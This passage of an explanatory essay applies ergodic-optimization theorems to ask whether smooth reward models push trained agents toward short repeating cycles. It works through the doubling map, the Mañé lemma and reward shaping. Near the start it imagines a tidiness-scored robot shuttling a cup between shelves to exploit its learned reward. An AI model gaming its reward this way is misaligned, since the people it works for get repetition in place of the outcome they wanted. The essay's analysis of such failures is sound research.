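# Does a smooth reward model push trained agents toward simple, repetitive behaviour?

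## The argument and the terms it uses

Many AI systems are trained with a reward model, which is a learned function, usually a neural network, that scores what the system does. Training changes the system to raise its scores. Reward models tend to be smooth, in the informal sense that similar situations get similar scores. The question is whether this smoothness by itself pushes a trained agent toward simple, repetitive behaviour, regardless of what the people whose judgements trained the reward model wanted.

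The reason to suspect that a smooth reward model pushes agents toward simple, repetitive behaviour comes from ergodic optimization, the branch of mathematics that studies which long-run behaviour of a system gives a function its highest average. For chaotic systems and smooth functions, that behaviour is usually a single repeating cycle of states. The field began in the 1990s, when several researchers fixed one chaotic system and asked how the best behaviour changed as they varied the function. Hunt and Ott (1996) came to the problem from the control of chaos and from "riddled" basins of attraction. Their numerical evidence, in *Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems Occur at Low Period*, suggested that the best behaviour is typically a short cycle.

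The answer matters for diagnosing faults in agents trained on a learned reward. Suppose a household robot, scored on tidiness, ends up carrying the same cup back and forth between two shelves. If smoothness itself favours loops, the natural remedy of collecting more ratings, to cover a case the raters presumably never saw, may not help much, because the improved reward model will be smooth too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a reward model must be accurate on pairs of examples and also stay stable when an agent optimises hard against it. A reward model could rank nearly every pair correctly and still give a loop the highest long-run average reward.

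The mathematical papers do not discuss reward models, so applying their theorems to trained agents is an inference that could fail at several points.

### Reward models

The usual recipe for a language model starts with comparisons. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a human labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A network r then learns to score responses so that the labellers' choices come out as likely as possible, on the assumption that a labeller prefers A to B with probability

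1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A lead of one point therefore means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. A well-fitted reward model might score a polite reply to a professor's email about two points above a curt one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

### States, orbits and averages

A state is a complete description of a system at one moment. For a traffic light, the states are green, amber and red. A map, T, takes each state to the next: green to amber, amber to red, and red to green. Applying T repeatedly produces a sequence of states called an orbit. An orbit that returns to its starting state is a periodic orbit, or cycle. Its period is the number of distinct states in it, which is 3 for the traffic light.

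Now let f be a reward on states, say 1 for green and 0 for the other two. The rewards run 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The long-run average is the limit, as n grows, of

( f(x) + f(T(x)) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹(x)) ) / n,

and here it is 1/3. A traffic light offers nothing to optimise, because every starting state gives the same average. Ergodic optimization is about systems with many different orbits to choose from.

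The standard small example is the doubling map. Its states are the numbers from 0 to 1, with the two ends glued together to make a circle, and T sends x to 2x modulo 1 (it doubles the number, then drops the whole part). In binary, doubling moves the binary point one place to the right, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crossed it, so T removes the first digit after the point. For example, the binary number 0.010101… is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which equals 1/3. Removing the first digit leaves 0.101010…, which is 2/3, and removing another brings back 1/3. So 1/3 and 2/3 form a cycle of period 2.

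Repeating any other block of digits also gives a cycle, while a sequence of digits that never settles into repetition gives an orbit that never settles into a cycle. The map is also chaotic. A small gap between two starting points doubles at every step, so a gap of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole circle in about twenty steps.

The digits also give a crude picture of an agent that writes a 0 or a 1 at each step. Its whole future is the sequence of binary digits of a number x, so choosing the best future is the same problem as choosing the best starting point x.

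### Invariant and maximizing measures

Two orbits can visit different points and still spend the same share of time in each region, and a long-run average depends only on those shares. An invariant measure gives the shares, which one application of T leaves unchanged. The measure for the 01 cycle puts half its weight on 1/3 and half on 2/3. Another invariant measure spreads its weight evenly over the circle, which is how the orbit of a randomly chosen starting point is distributed. The close counterpart in reinforcement learning is the stationary state distribution, which *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines as the long-run average of the probability of finding the agent in each state under a fixed policy.

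M(f) is the highest long-run average reward that any orbit can reach. A maximizing measure is an invariant measure whose average reward equals M(f). At least one exists if T and f are continuous and the set of states is compact (the circle is), as Jenkinson (2017) notes in *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems*.

Take the reward f(x) = −cos 2πx on the doubling map. Its peak is at x = 1/2, where the reward is 1. But T sends 1/2 to 0, and 0 to itself, and the reward at 0 is −1. An agent that heads for the highest-scoring state gets one good step and then the worst possible reward for ever. On the 01 cycle the reward is 1/2 at both points, so the average is 1/2, and no orbit does better. To see this, write c for cos 2πx and c′ for the same quantity one step later. Since c′ = 2c² − 1, a little algebra gives

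f(x) = 1/2 − (2/3)(c + 1/2)² + (1/3)(c′ − c).

When we add this up along an orbit, the last term cancels from each step to the next, leaving only a contribution from the two ends, which vanishes in the long-run average. The squared term can only lower the total. So no orbit can average more than 1/2, and an orbit reaches 1/2 only if it spends essentially all its time where c = −1/2, which means at or very near 1/3 and 2/3. The unique maximizing measure is therefore the one supported on the 01 cycle.

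The answer is not always so easy to guess. For f(x) = sin 2πx, which is a cosine shifted by a quarter-turn, Jenkinson gives the cycle with the highest average as the one with digits 0001, which runs through 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. Its average is about 0.484, compared with about 0.441 for the cycle with digits 001 and zero for a random starting point.

### What counts as smooth

"Smooth" here means Lipschitz. A function is Lipschitz if, for some fixed number L, its value changes by at most L times the distance moved. The smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. The wave −cos 2πx has Lipschitz constant 2π, its steepest slope. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 is not Lipschitz, because two points on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together while their rewards still differ by 1.

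If two possible futures for the agent that writes digits agree on their next n digits, they are numbers at most 1/2ⁿ apart, so their Lipschitz rewards differ by at most L/2ⁿ. The reward therefore depends mostly on the next few choices, and exponentially less on later ones.

### The argument in premises

1. Learned rewards are smooth, or at least simple.
2. Training pushes an agent toward the behaviour with the highest long-run average reward.
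3. When a reward is smooth, short cycles have the highest long-run average.
4. So training on a learned reward favours repetition.

The premise about learned rewards allows either of two properties, having a short description or being Lipschitz, and neither implies the other. The function that jumps at x = 1/2 can be described in one line but is not Lipschitz, while a Lipschitz function can have so many small wiggles that no short description fits it. The theorems on cycles need the Lipschitz property. An ordinary neural network has it on any bounded set of inputs, but L may be so large that the function looks much like one with jumps.

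As for what training maximises, one branch of reinforcement learning fits the premise exactly. In *average-reward* problems, according to *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026), performance depends on long-run, steady-state behaviour. The more common discounted objective multiplies each later reward by a further factor γ below 1, so early rewards count for more and the agent has an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps if γ is 0.99. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends the average criterion for cycling and continuing tasks, where the optimal policy keeps going through the same states. (Repetition there is no surprise, since it is what the task calls for.)

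Language models fit the premise less well. Zeng and colleagues describe a reward model that scores a prompt and a complete response together. The basic objective is the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a default policy, with no average over an infinite future.

### Four meanings of "simple"

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "simple, repetitive behaviour" could mean that the behaviour is periodic, that its period is short, that it has zero entropy, or that it has a short description. Entropy is the rate at which a behaviour produces new information, which is one bit per step for a fair coin and zero for a cycle. A behaviour can have some of these properties without the others, as four sequences of digits for the doubling map show.

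| Digits | Periodic | Short period | Zero entropy | Short description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01, repeated | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A random block of a million digits, repeated | yes | no | yes | no |
| The Fibonacci word, 0100101001001… | no | no | yes | yes |
| The binary numbers in order, 0 1 10 11 100… | no | no | no | yes |

The Fibonacci word is the sequence produced by starting with 0 and repeatedly replacing each 0 by 01 and each 1 by 0. It never becomes periodic, but it contains only 11 different blocks of ten digits out of a possible 1,024, so anyone watching an agent that behaved this way would call it repetitive. It belongs to a family called Sturmian sequences. Bochi (2017) points out in *Ergodic optimization of Birkhoff averages and Lyapunov exponents* that these sequences have linear complexity as well as zero entropy, meaning that the number of different blocks grows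 only in proportion to their length. By contrast, the million-digit cycle is periodic, but someone who watched it for a few thousand steps would not notice the repetition.

So proving that the best behaviour is a cycle does not settle whether a trained agent will look repetitive. That depends much more on the cycle's length, the subject of Hunt and Ott's original claim. They varied a parameter in the reward and found that the share of parameter values whose best cycle has period p or more falls exponentially as p grows. Zoldi and Greenside (1997), in *Comment on "Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems"*, replied with a counterexample from the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system. When the goal was to maximise heat transport, the shortest cycles did worse than ordinary chaotic motion, and the largest averages came from longer cycles.

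Mathematicians often don't specify which meaning they intend. Bochi (2018), in the talk *Optimization of Lyapunov Exponents*, states the general conjecture in terms of "low complexity", which can mean anything from zero entropy to a single periodic orbit. That range is fine for a research programme, but it leaves open whether an agent will settle into a repeating cycle, which is what we most want to predict.

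### The strong form and the weak form

The claim that smooth rewards favour cycles also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, whenever a Lipschitz reward has exactly one maximizing measure, that measure sits on a periodic orbit, or cycle. In the weak form, a smooth reward usually singles out a cycle. The strong form needs the condition "exactly one" because a constant reward is perfectly smooth, yet every behaviour scores equally well under it.

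The strong form is false, and even some cosine waves on the doubling map are exceptions. If it were true, the argument would be far more alarming, because nobody could write a smooth reward whose only best behaviour was open-ended. The weak form allows such rewards, and the concern is with what happens when nobody deliberately designs one.

Mathematicians also have two definitions of "usually". Huang, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Typical periodic optimization for dynamical systems*, say that a system has typical periodic optimization if there is an open dense set of Lipschitz rewards, each of which has a single periodic orbit as its only maximizing measure. "Dense" means that every Lipschitz reward has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and "open" means that a small enough change to a member leaves it in the set. Two rewards count as close only if their difference is small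 in both value and slope, so adding a low but jagged ripple is not a small change. Gonzalo Contreras proved in 2016 that expanding maps, including the doubling map, have typical periodic optimization. Properties that hold on a topologically large set like this one are called *generic*.

Under the other definition, which is probabilistic, a property is *prevalent* if, roughly, there is a way to randomly perturb rewards that gives any reward the property with probability one. Hao, Koval and Li (2026) proved in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures* that periodic optimization is prevalent among Lipschitz rewards on subshifts of finite type, which are systems of symbol sequences that avoid a finite list of forbidden blocks.

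Neither definition implies the other. For example, a generic property can be improbable. One can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and put a small interval around each, halving the length each time so that the lengths add up to 1/100. Together the intervals form an open dense set, but a random number between 0 and 1 has at most a 1% chance of falling in it. The probabilistic results therefore matter for the weak form, because a generic property need not be likely.

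Even "likely" refers to rewards with a random perturbation added, and reward models aren't produced that way. Human judgements, the network's architecture and the training run all help determine a reward model, and a whole family of rewards can be exceptions, as the constant ones are. Applying the weak form to a particular reward model therefore assumes that nothing in the fitting process favours such exceptions. This is a claim about machine learning, and no theorem on the doubling map can prove it.

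## Why smooth rewards usually favour a single repeating cycle

The weak form of the claim began as a 1999 conjecture by Guocheng Yuan and Brian Hunt. It concerns uniformly hyperbolic systems, which separate nearby states at a steady exponential rate, and holds that in these systems the best behaviour is a single cycle for an open dense set of smooth rewards. The proof took twenty years and came in two stages, as Jenkinson (2026) recounts in *(Joint) Typical Periodic Optimization*. Each step relies on a property of the reward or the dynamics, and the comparison with a trained agent could fail if those properties don't hold.

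### The theorems

Contreras proved the theorem for expanding maps in *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit* (2013; journal version 2016). The states form a compact metric space, and T is a Lipschitz map. Near each state, T can be run backwards through finitely many inverse branches, each of which shrinks distances by a factor of at least λ, for some fixed λ > 1. The doubling map has two such branches, x/2 and (x + 1)/2, with λ = 2. Under these assumptions, T has typical periodic optimization, so a single cycle wins for an open dense set of Lipschitz rewards. The theorem puts no limit on the dimension of the state space and does not require every state to be reachable from every other.

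Many chaotic systems are reversible, and a reversible system on a compact space can't stretch in every direction at once. It stretches in some directions and squeezes in others, as the map (x, y) ↦ (2x + y, x + y) does on a torus. Huang, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodic optimization theory for a class of typical maps*, proved the result for such systems. They assume that T is Lipschitz on a compact metric space and has two further properties:

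- *Shadowing.* Two orbits that stay close for n steps are exponentially closer in the middle of that stretch than at its ends, and any list of states that nearly forms a cycle lies near a true cycle.
- *The Mañé property.* Every smooth reward has a correction term of the kind described below.

Expanding maps have both properties, and so do the standard reversible examples (Anosov diffeomorphisms and Axiom A attractors). The conclusion holds for rewards that are Lipschitz, continuously differentiable or Hölder. A Hölder reward changes by at most a constant times some fixed power, between 0 and 1, of the distance moved. The conclusion also holds for reward per unit of time when some steps take longer than others.

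Uniform stretching is not necessary. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Ground states and periodic orbits for expanding Thurston maps*, study maps of the sphere with critical points, near which the map squeezes states together. (Squaring does this near 0, taking a point at distance 0.01 to distance 0.0001.) They require that each critical point have a finite forward orbit and that the map still expand overall, in a weaker sense. One example is T(z) = 1 − 2/z², whose critical points are 0 and ∞. It takes 0 to ∞, then to 1, then to −1, where it stays. For these maps and a generic Hölder reward, the best behaviour is again a single cycle, which stays best under small changes to the reward. As far as Li and Zhang know, this was the first full proof for Hölder rewards in a system that does not expand uniformly.

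The correction term isn't strictly necessary either. In their 2026 paper on symbol sequences, Huang and colleagues proved that typical periodic optimization holds for every sofic shift, even though the Mañé property can fail for these shifts. One sofic shift is the set of sequences of 0s and 1s in which every run of 0s between two 1s has even length.

All these theorems fix T and vary only f, but an engineer usually knows both only approximately. Hao, Huang and colleagues let both vary in *Joint typical periodic optimization*. They found an open dense set of pairs (T, f) for which a single cycle is best, when T ranges over expanding maps (on a compact, locally connected space) or over Anosov diffeomorphisms. For these pairs, a cycle remains the best behaviour even if the model of the environment and the reward are both slightly wrong. This does not follow from the theorems for fixed T, because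 a set of pairs can be large for each T without being large among all pairs.

They also cover the maps x ↦ βx modulo 1 on an interval, for β > 1, although the result for fixed T fails for some values of β. For example, it fails for β = 2 if the ends of the interval are not glued together. If f(x) = x, the long-run average is the share of 1s among the binary digits, and repeating cycles such as 1110 and 11110 bring it closer to 1 as they get longer. But an invariant measure with an average of 1 would have to be concentrated at the point 1, which T sends to 0, so there is no maximizing measure. In a sequel subtitled *Systems with stable hyperbolicity*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2026) add several families, including all smooth maps of an interval or circle and the logistic maps x ↦ ax(1 − x) with a between 0 and 4. Not all of these are chaotic. With a = 2, every starting point strictly between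 0 and 1 settles at 1/2, so the best behaviour there is, unsurprisingly, a fixed point.

A maximizing measure can be unique without chaos, and it need not be periodic. *Typical uniqueness in ergodic optimization* (Jenkinson, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that ties are rare for every continuous map on a compact space. The Lipschitz rewards with more than one maximizing measure all lie within countably many hypersurfaces, which are thin in the way that a curve is thin in the plane. When T rotates a circle by an irrational angle, there is only one invariant measure, so it is the unique maximizing measure for every reward, but it isn't periodic because the rotation has no cycles. Chaos matters for periodicity because it provides a huge supply of cycles that come close to everything else the system can do.

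### Correcting the reward

The reward −cos 2πx showed that the highest-scoring state can be a trap. The Mañé lemma removes such traps by adding a term that changes no long-run average. It is named after Ricardo Mañé, who studied a parallel problem in mechanics. For an expanding map T and a Lipschitz reward f, there is a Lipschitz function V such that, for every state x,

f(x) + V(x) − V(T(x)) ≤ M(f).

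The added term V(x) − V(T(x)) is a *coboundary*. Along an orbit it cancels from each step to the next, as in the calculation for −cos 2πx, so adding up n steps leaves

f(x) + f(T(x)) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹(x)) ≤ n·M(f) + V(Tⁿ(x)) − V(x).

The last two terms are bounded, so they vanish in the long-run average. The inequality also limits short-term gains, because the total reward over n steps can exceed n·M(f) by at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of V.

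For −cos 2πx, M(f) is 1/2 and V is (1/3) cos 2πx. Since V ranges from −1/3 to 1/3, the total reward over any n steps is at most n/2 + 2/3.

For a general f we can write V down by looking at the past. Jenkinson uses

V(x) = the supremum of f(y) + f(T(y)) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹(y)) − n·M(f),

taken over all n ≥ 1 and all states y with Tⁿ(y) = x. Treat M(f) as par for each step. Then V(x) is the best surplus over par with which an agent can arrive at x. The inequality follows almost at once. Any past that leads to x also leads to T(x) after one more step, and that step adds f(x) − M(f). So V(T(x)) is at least V(x) + f(x) − M(f), which is the lemma rearranged.

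That argument did not use smoothness. Smoothness comes in when we check that V is finite and Lipschitz. On the doubling map, a past of n steps is a block of n digits in front of x. Take two points x and x′ at distance d, and put the same block in front of both. One step back they are d/2 apart, two steps back d/4, and so on, so the total rewards of the two pasts differ by at most

L·(d/2 + d/4 + d/8 + …) = L·d,

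where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Whatever surplus an agent can bring to x, it can therefore bring to x′ as well, give or take L·d, so V has Lipschitz constant at most L. The same sum shows that V is finite. Repeating the block for ever gives a cycle, whose average cannot exceed M(f), and the past that led to x earned at most L more in total than one lap of that cycle. For a general expanding map the series is L·d·(1/λ + 1/λ² + …), so the Lipschitz constant of V is at most L/(λ − 1).

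Continuity alone is not enough for this argument. A continuous reward can differ by 1/k between points that are 1/2ᵏ apart, so the differences going back in time could add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite sum. The bound also gets looser as λ approaches 1, so weak chaos makes the correction harder to control even when the reward is smooth.

V reduces a problem about infinite futures to one about single states. The corrected reward never exceeds M(f), and its average under a maximizing measure is exactly M(f), so the measure can only put weight on states where the corrected reward equals M(f). We then look for the best behaviour among orbits that never leave that set of states.

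### Value functions and reward shaping

Reinforcement learning has a close counterpart to V. In average-reward problems, the *relative value function* h records how much an agent can still earn from a given state, over and above the best long-run average ρ at each step. It satisfies the Bellman equation

h(state) + ρ = the maximum, over actions, of reward + h(next state).

Contreras obtains his V by solving an equation of the same form,

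V(x) + M(f) = the maximum, over states y with T(y) = x, of f(y) + V(y).

Jenkinson notes that similar equations arise in optimal control over an infinite horizon. They differ only in the direction of time, since the maximum here is over the states that could have come before x.

The agent that writes digits runs the doubling map backwards. Its state is everything it has written so far, latest digit first, read as a binary number x. Writing the digit a takes it from x to (x + a)/2, which is one of the two states that the doubling map sends to x. If f scores the new state, then V is this agent's relative value function and M(f) is its best average reward. A Lipschitz f then depends mostly on the latest few digits, as one might expect of a reward for recent output. Reversing time reverses the order of the digits in each cycle, so every cycle remains a cycle of the same length.

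The coboundary has its own counterpart. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one can add a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ, without changing which policies are optimal. They called this *potential-based reward shaping*, and engineers use it to give an agent hints about progress. Here γ is the discount factor. With no discounting, γ is 1, and choosing Φ = −V gives exactly V(x) − V(T(x)). In these terms, the Mañé lemma guarantees a smooth shaping term after which no state scores above the best long-run average. Shaping cannot rescue an agent from a loop that the original reward makes optimal, because every shaped version of that reward has the same best loop. (It might still change which behaviour a learning algorithm finds first.)

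### An example with two digits

Jenkinson's survey has an example small enough to do by hand. The states are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, T removes the first digit, and two sequences that agree on exactly their first n digits are 1/2ⁿ apart. With digits x₁, x₂, … the reward is

f(x) = θx₁ + x₂ − (θ + 2)x₁x₂,

where θ is any real number. It depends only on the first two digits, so it is Lipschitz for this distance. Take V(x) = c·x₁, so that the coboundary is c(x₁ − x₂), and choose c = (1 − θ)/2 when θ is above −1 and c = 1 when it is below. The table gives the reward for each pair of digits before and after this correction.

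| First two digits | Reward f | Corrected, θ above −1 | Corrected, θ below −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | (1 + θ)/2 | 0 |
| 10 | θ | (1 + θ)/2 | 1 + θ |
| 11 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When θ is above −1, the pairs 01 and 10 share the highest corrected score. Only an alternating sequence consists entirely of those pairs, so the best behaviour is to repeat 01, which gives an average reward of (1 + θ)/2. When θ is below −1, the highest corrected score is 0, for the pairs 00 and 01. But 01 must be followed by 10 or 11, which both score less, so the best behaviour is to write 0 for ever. This is hard to see from the raw reward because, at θ = −1.5, the pair 01 has the highest raw score. But going back from 1 to 0 loses 1.5 points, so each round trip loses half a point overall.

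At exactly θ = −1, the corrected score is 0 for every pair except 11, so all sequences without two 1s in a row tie with an average of 0. They include both cycles, the Fibonacci word, and random-looking sequences with an entropy of up to about 0.69 bits per digit. In this simplest case, the exception to "usually" is a single value of θ. On either side of it, a single cycle is optimal and remains so if f changes slightly.

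The theorems guarantee that a cycle has the highest average reward, but they set no minimum margin, and the margin can be tiny. At θ = −0.98, for example, the cycle 01 averages 0.01 and writing 0 for ever averages 0.

### From an optimal orbit to a nearby cycle

Suppose the best behaviour for some reward on the doubling map does not repeat. We want to show that some cycle does almost as well.

Let q be a point on an optimal orbit, chosen so that the corrected reward equals M(f) at every step. The orbit lies in a compact space, so it keeps returning close to places it has been. Suppose that after p steps it returns to within δ of q, meaning that the digits of q from place p + 1 onwards begin like those of q. Repeating the first p digits of q for ever gives a true cycle that *shadows* the optimal orbit for one lap. The two orbits start very close together, and the distance between them doubles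 at each step, reaching about δ/2 at the end of the lap. These distances form a geometric series whose sum is at most δ, however long the lap is.

The corrected reward combines f, V and V∘T, whose Lipschitz constants are at most L, L and 2L, so its own Lipschitz constant is at most 4L. The total corrected reward over one lap of the cycle is therefore at most 4Lδ below p·M(f). The coboundary terms, V and V∘T, cancel over the lap, so the same bound holds for the original reward.

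When the Fibonacci word is optimal, a short cycle can earn almost as much. Shifting the word by eight places leaves its first eleven digits unchanged, so δ is at most 1/2,048. An agent that stopped exploring and repeated 01001010 would therefore lose at most L/4,096 per step on average, under any reward for which the Fibonacci word is optimal.

### Making the cycle win outright

Almost as good is still second best. To put the cycle first, replace f by

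f(x) − ε·(distance from x to the cycle),

where ε is small. This is a small change in both value and slope. It costs nothing on the cycle and something everywhere else. The difficulty is that the old optimum is very close to the cycle, so it loses very little.

The cycle wins if the smallest gap between two of its points is large enough compared with δ. The required ratio depends on f and ε but not on the cycle. The doubling map doubles small distances, so an orbit that never merges with the cycle must eventually move away from it. As it does, its distance from the cycle at most doubles at each step, so at some step that distance lies between a quarter and a half of the smallest gap. At that step the orbit loses at least ε/4 times the gap. Before then, it can have gained on the cycle only by an amount proportional to δ, because the cycle was already within 4Lδ of perfect on each lap.

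For cycles that shadow the Fibonacci word, the ratio grows quickly.

| Period of the cycle | Return distance δ, at most | Smallest gap | Gap divided by δ, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/64 | 1/31 | 2 |
| 8 | 1/2,048 | 1/255 | 8 |
| 13 | 1/524,288 | 1/8,191 | 64 |
| 21 | about 1 in 4.3 billion | 1/2,097,151 | 2,048 |

However small ε is, some cycle on this list is therefore well enough spaced, and an adjustment of size ε hands it the win.

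An arbitrary optimal orbit may not readily yield a well-spaced cycle, and finding one was the hard part of the conjecture. Huang, Lian and colleagues start from a theorem of Xavier Bressaud and Anthony Quas. For any power k, and for n large enough, there is a cycle of period at most n whose points have a total distance of less than 1/nᵏ from the set containing the optimal behaviour. If two points of this cycle are too close together, they cut it there. Both pieces are nearly closed loops, and one of them is at most half as long as the original. They keep that piece and use shadowing to turn it into a true cycle, which multiplies the error by at most a constant C. Each cut at least halves the period, so there can be no more than about log₂ n cuts, and the error grows by a factor of at most roughly n to the power log₂ C. Choosing k larger than log₂ C at the outset keeps the final error tiny.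 The process ends with either a well-spaced cycle or a single fixed point, for which spacing is not an issue.

Contreras had proved the same result by contradiction. If an optimal orbit had no well-spaced near-returns, every near-return would contain further near-returns, and so on. Counting them shows that very close returns must be exponentially far apart in time, so the behaviour must have positive entropy. This contradicts Ian Morris's 2008 proof that the maximizing measure has zero entropy for a generic Lipschitz reward. The later argument doesn't use entropy, which is why it also works for reversible systems.

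The cycle also remains optimal after any further change to the reward that is small enough in both value and slope. The change must be smaller when the cycle is longer or its points are closer together. So every reward has, arbitrarily close to it, an open set of rewards that share the same optimal cycle, and together these sets form the open dense set in the theorem.

The adjustment in this proof is designed to favour one chosen cycle by penalising distance from it. The proof therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary fitting errors would produce a reward that is highest for periodic behaviour.

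### Rewards that are only continuous

Rewards that are continuous but need not be Lipschitz typically favour behaviour that covers the whole state space. Jenkinson sets out a theorem that Morris proved in 2010 for expanding and Anosov maps with an orbit that visits every region, provided the state space is more than a single fixed point. For such a map, a generic continuous reward has exactly one maximizing measure, and that measure gives positive weight to every region. An agent that followed it would keep returning even to states with very low rewards.

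Adding low, narrow ridges to a reward can make a long, complicated cycle beat a short one. Under −cos 2πx, the cycle 01 has the highest average reward, 1/2. A much longer cycle could repeat 01 many thousands of times, run once through every possible block of ten digits, and then start again. The run through the blocks takes up little of this cycle, so the cycle's average is 1/2 − η for some very small η. If we add a narrow ridge of height 2η to the reward at each point of the long cycle, with each ridge falling to zero before it reaches 1/3 or 2/3, the long cycle averages at least 1/2 + η, while 01 still averages 1/2.

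No value of the reward has changed by more than 2η, which is negligible if we compare continuous functions only by their values. But some points of the long cycle are so close to 1/3 that the ridge has to be extremely steep, and a limit on slope rules it out. Without that limit, one can repeat the trick with longer blocks and lower ridges, and each round favours behaviour that visits more of the space.

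The Mañé lemma must fail for rewards whose unique best behaviour goes everywhere. If a continuous V existed, the corrected reward would equal M(f) wherever the best behaviour goes, and therefore everywhere. Every behaviour would then average M(f), so the best behaviour would not be unique. Such rewards are typical, but when Jenkinson wrote the survey nobody had managed to write one down explicitly.

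Morris's theorem also shows that the maximizing measure has zero entropy, so even these rewards favour simplicity in one respect. Zero entropy, one of the four meanings of "simple", is therefore typical for both kinds of reward. The Lipschitz condition typically makes the orbit close into a repeating cycle instead of wandering everywhere.

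## How long the best cycle is, from one dimension to many

The theorems put no limit on the length of the best cycle, so we can't infer from them whether an agent that follows it would look repetitive. Most of what we know about length comes from experiments on simple chaotic maps and from one family of rewards that mathematicians understand completely.

### The experiments

Hunt and Ott's standard example was the doubling map with the reward cos 2π(x − θ), a smooth wave that peaks at x = θ and moves once round the circle as θ runs from 0 to 1. Grant (2005), in *Finding Optimal Orbits of Chaotic Systems*, describes their method as brute force. Hunt and Ott listed every cycle up to period 24, more than a million in all, and compared the average rewards for each value of θ. For most values, a short cycle had the highest average reward.

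Grant repeated the search at 10,000 evenly spaced values of θ, and also ran it on the tent and logistic maps and on two maps of the plane (Kaplan–Yorke and Hénon). The search can't rule out a better cycle of period 25 or more, so for the doubling map Grant also calculated an upper bound on M(f), using a correction term like the one in the Mañé lemma. At all 10,000 values of θ, the bound was within 0.00004 of the average of a cycle that Grant had found, so a longer cycle could improve on that average by at most 0.00004.

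De Lima and Caldas (2020), in *Growth and performance of the periodic orbits of a nonlinear driven oscillator*, tried the same kind of reward on a different map of the circle, derived from a regularly kicked oscillator. They checked periods up to 100, and again the best cycles were usually short.

For the doubling map, we can calculate the shares directly. Each cycle is best on an interval of θ, which ends where inserting one extra block of digits into the endlessly repeated cycle would leave the total reward unchanged. Solving for these end points gives the following table.

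| Period of the best cycle | Cycles that can win | Share of all θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29.9% |
| 2 | 01 | 16.0% |
| 3 | 001, 011 | 17.6% |
| 4 | 0001, 0111 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 00001, 00101, 01011, 01111 | 11.6% |
| 6 or more | all the rest | 15.0% |

The share does not fall at every step, because some periods have more cycles that can be best than others. The interval for a single cycle shrinks more regularly, from 16.0% of the circle for 01 to 8.8% for 001, 4.9% for 0001 and 2.8% for 00001, so each extra digit nearly halves it. For N above 1, fewer than N cycles of period N can be best, and their number grows too slowly to make up for the halving. The share therefore falls exponentially overall, as Hunt and Ott saw.

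### Which cycles can win

Thierry Bousch proved in 2000 that each of these waves has exactly one maximizing measure, which is always Sturmian. The Sturmian family includes cycles as well as the Fibonacci word. On the doubling map, an invariant measure is Sturmian if it fits inside a semicircle. In terms of digits, the 1s are spread as evenly as possible, so 00101 is Sturmian and 00011 is not. It makes sense that orbits inside a semicircle do well, since the wave is positive on the semicircle centred at θ and negative on the other half.

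Only 180 of the nearly 1.5 million cycles with periods up to 24 are Sturmian. So even when the best cycle for one of these waves is fairly long, it is about as orderly as a cycle of its length can be.

Bousch also showed that every Sturmian measure is best for some θ. Jenkinson explains that a non-repeating one is best at only a single value of θ, while each cycle is best throughout its own interval. The values of θ that give non-repeating measures have total length zero, so a value drawn at random gives a cycle with probability one. Jenkinson adds that the exact match with Sturmian measures depends to some extent on the choice of a simple wave, although the same measures appear in many similar problems.

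### A worked case

At θ = 1/4 the reward is sin 2πx, which peaks a quarter of the way round the circle. The best cycle is 0001, and comparing it with the next-best cycles shows why the best period is four.

| Cycle | Period | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | 3 | 0.441 |
| 0001 | 4 | 0.484 |
| 00001 | 5 | 0.444 |
| 0001001 | 7 | 0.471 |

An agent can't stay at the peak, because doubling takes 1/4 to 1/2 and then to 0. It can instead start a little above 0, double its way through the high-reward region, and return to the start. On the cycle 0001, the rewards are 0.41, 0.74, 0.99 and −0.21. The cycle 001 starts closer to the peak but ends further past it, where the reward is −0.43. The cycle 00001 ends less far past the peak, but it starts at 1/31, where the reward is only 0.20.

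The winning cycle stays best while θ lies between about 0.217 and 0.266, so the peak could move right by 0.016 before another cycle did better.

### Why long cycles are fragile

The cycle 0001001 is 0001 followed by 001. Its average reward is 0.471, close to the weighted mean of the averages for those two pieces, 0.466. The figures are close because, under a smooth reward, a long cycle scores about the same as its pieces do when each repeats on its own. Hao and colleagues prove a general version of this for symbol sequences. They cut a cycle wherever it nearly returns to an earlier state, and each cut changes the total reward by at most an amount proportional to L and to the distance between the two states.

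So when the best cycle is long, some shorter cycles always score almost as well. For the doubling map, we can calculate how small a change in the reward would make one of them score higher than the long cycle.

Suppose a cycle with N points has the highest average reward, M(f), under a reward with Lipschitz constant L, and let δ be the smallest distance between two of its points. Cutting the cycle at that pair and repeating each piece forever gives two new cycles. By the shadowing calculation in the last section, each new cycle's total reward over one lap is within Lδ of the total for the stretch it copies. The two stretches together average M(f), and neither new cycle can average more than that, so each falls short of M(f) by at most 2Lδ in total over one lap.

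Now take the shorter of the two, which has p points, where p is at most N/2, and subtract ε times the distance to it from the reward, as in the last section. The old winner loses by this, because its points are at least δ apart and there are at least twice as many of them, so they can't all crowd around the points of the shorter cycle. Adding up the distances shows that its average distance from the shorter cycle is at least

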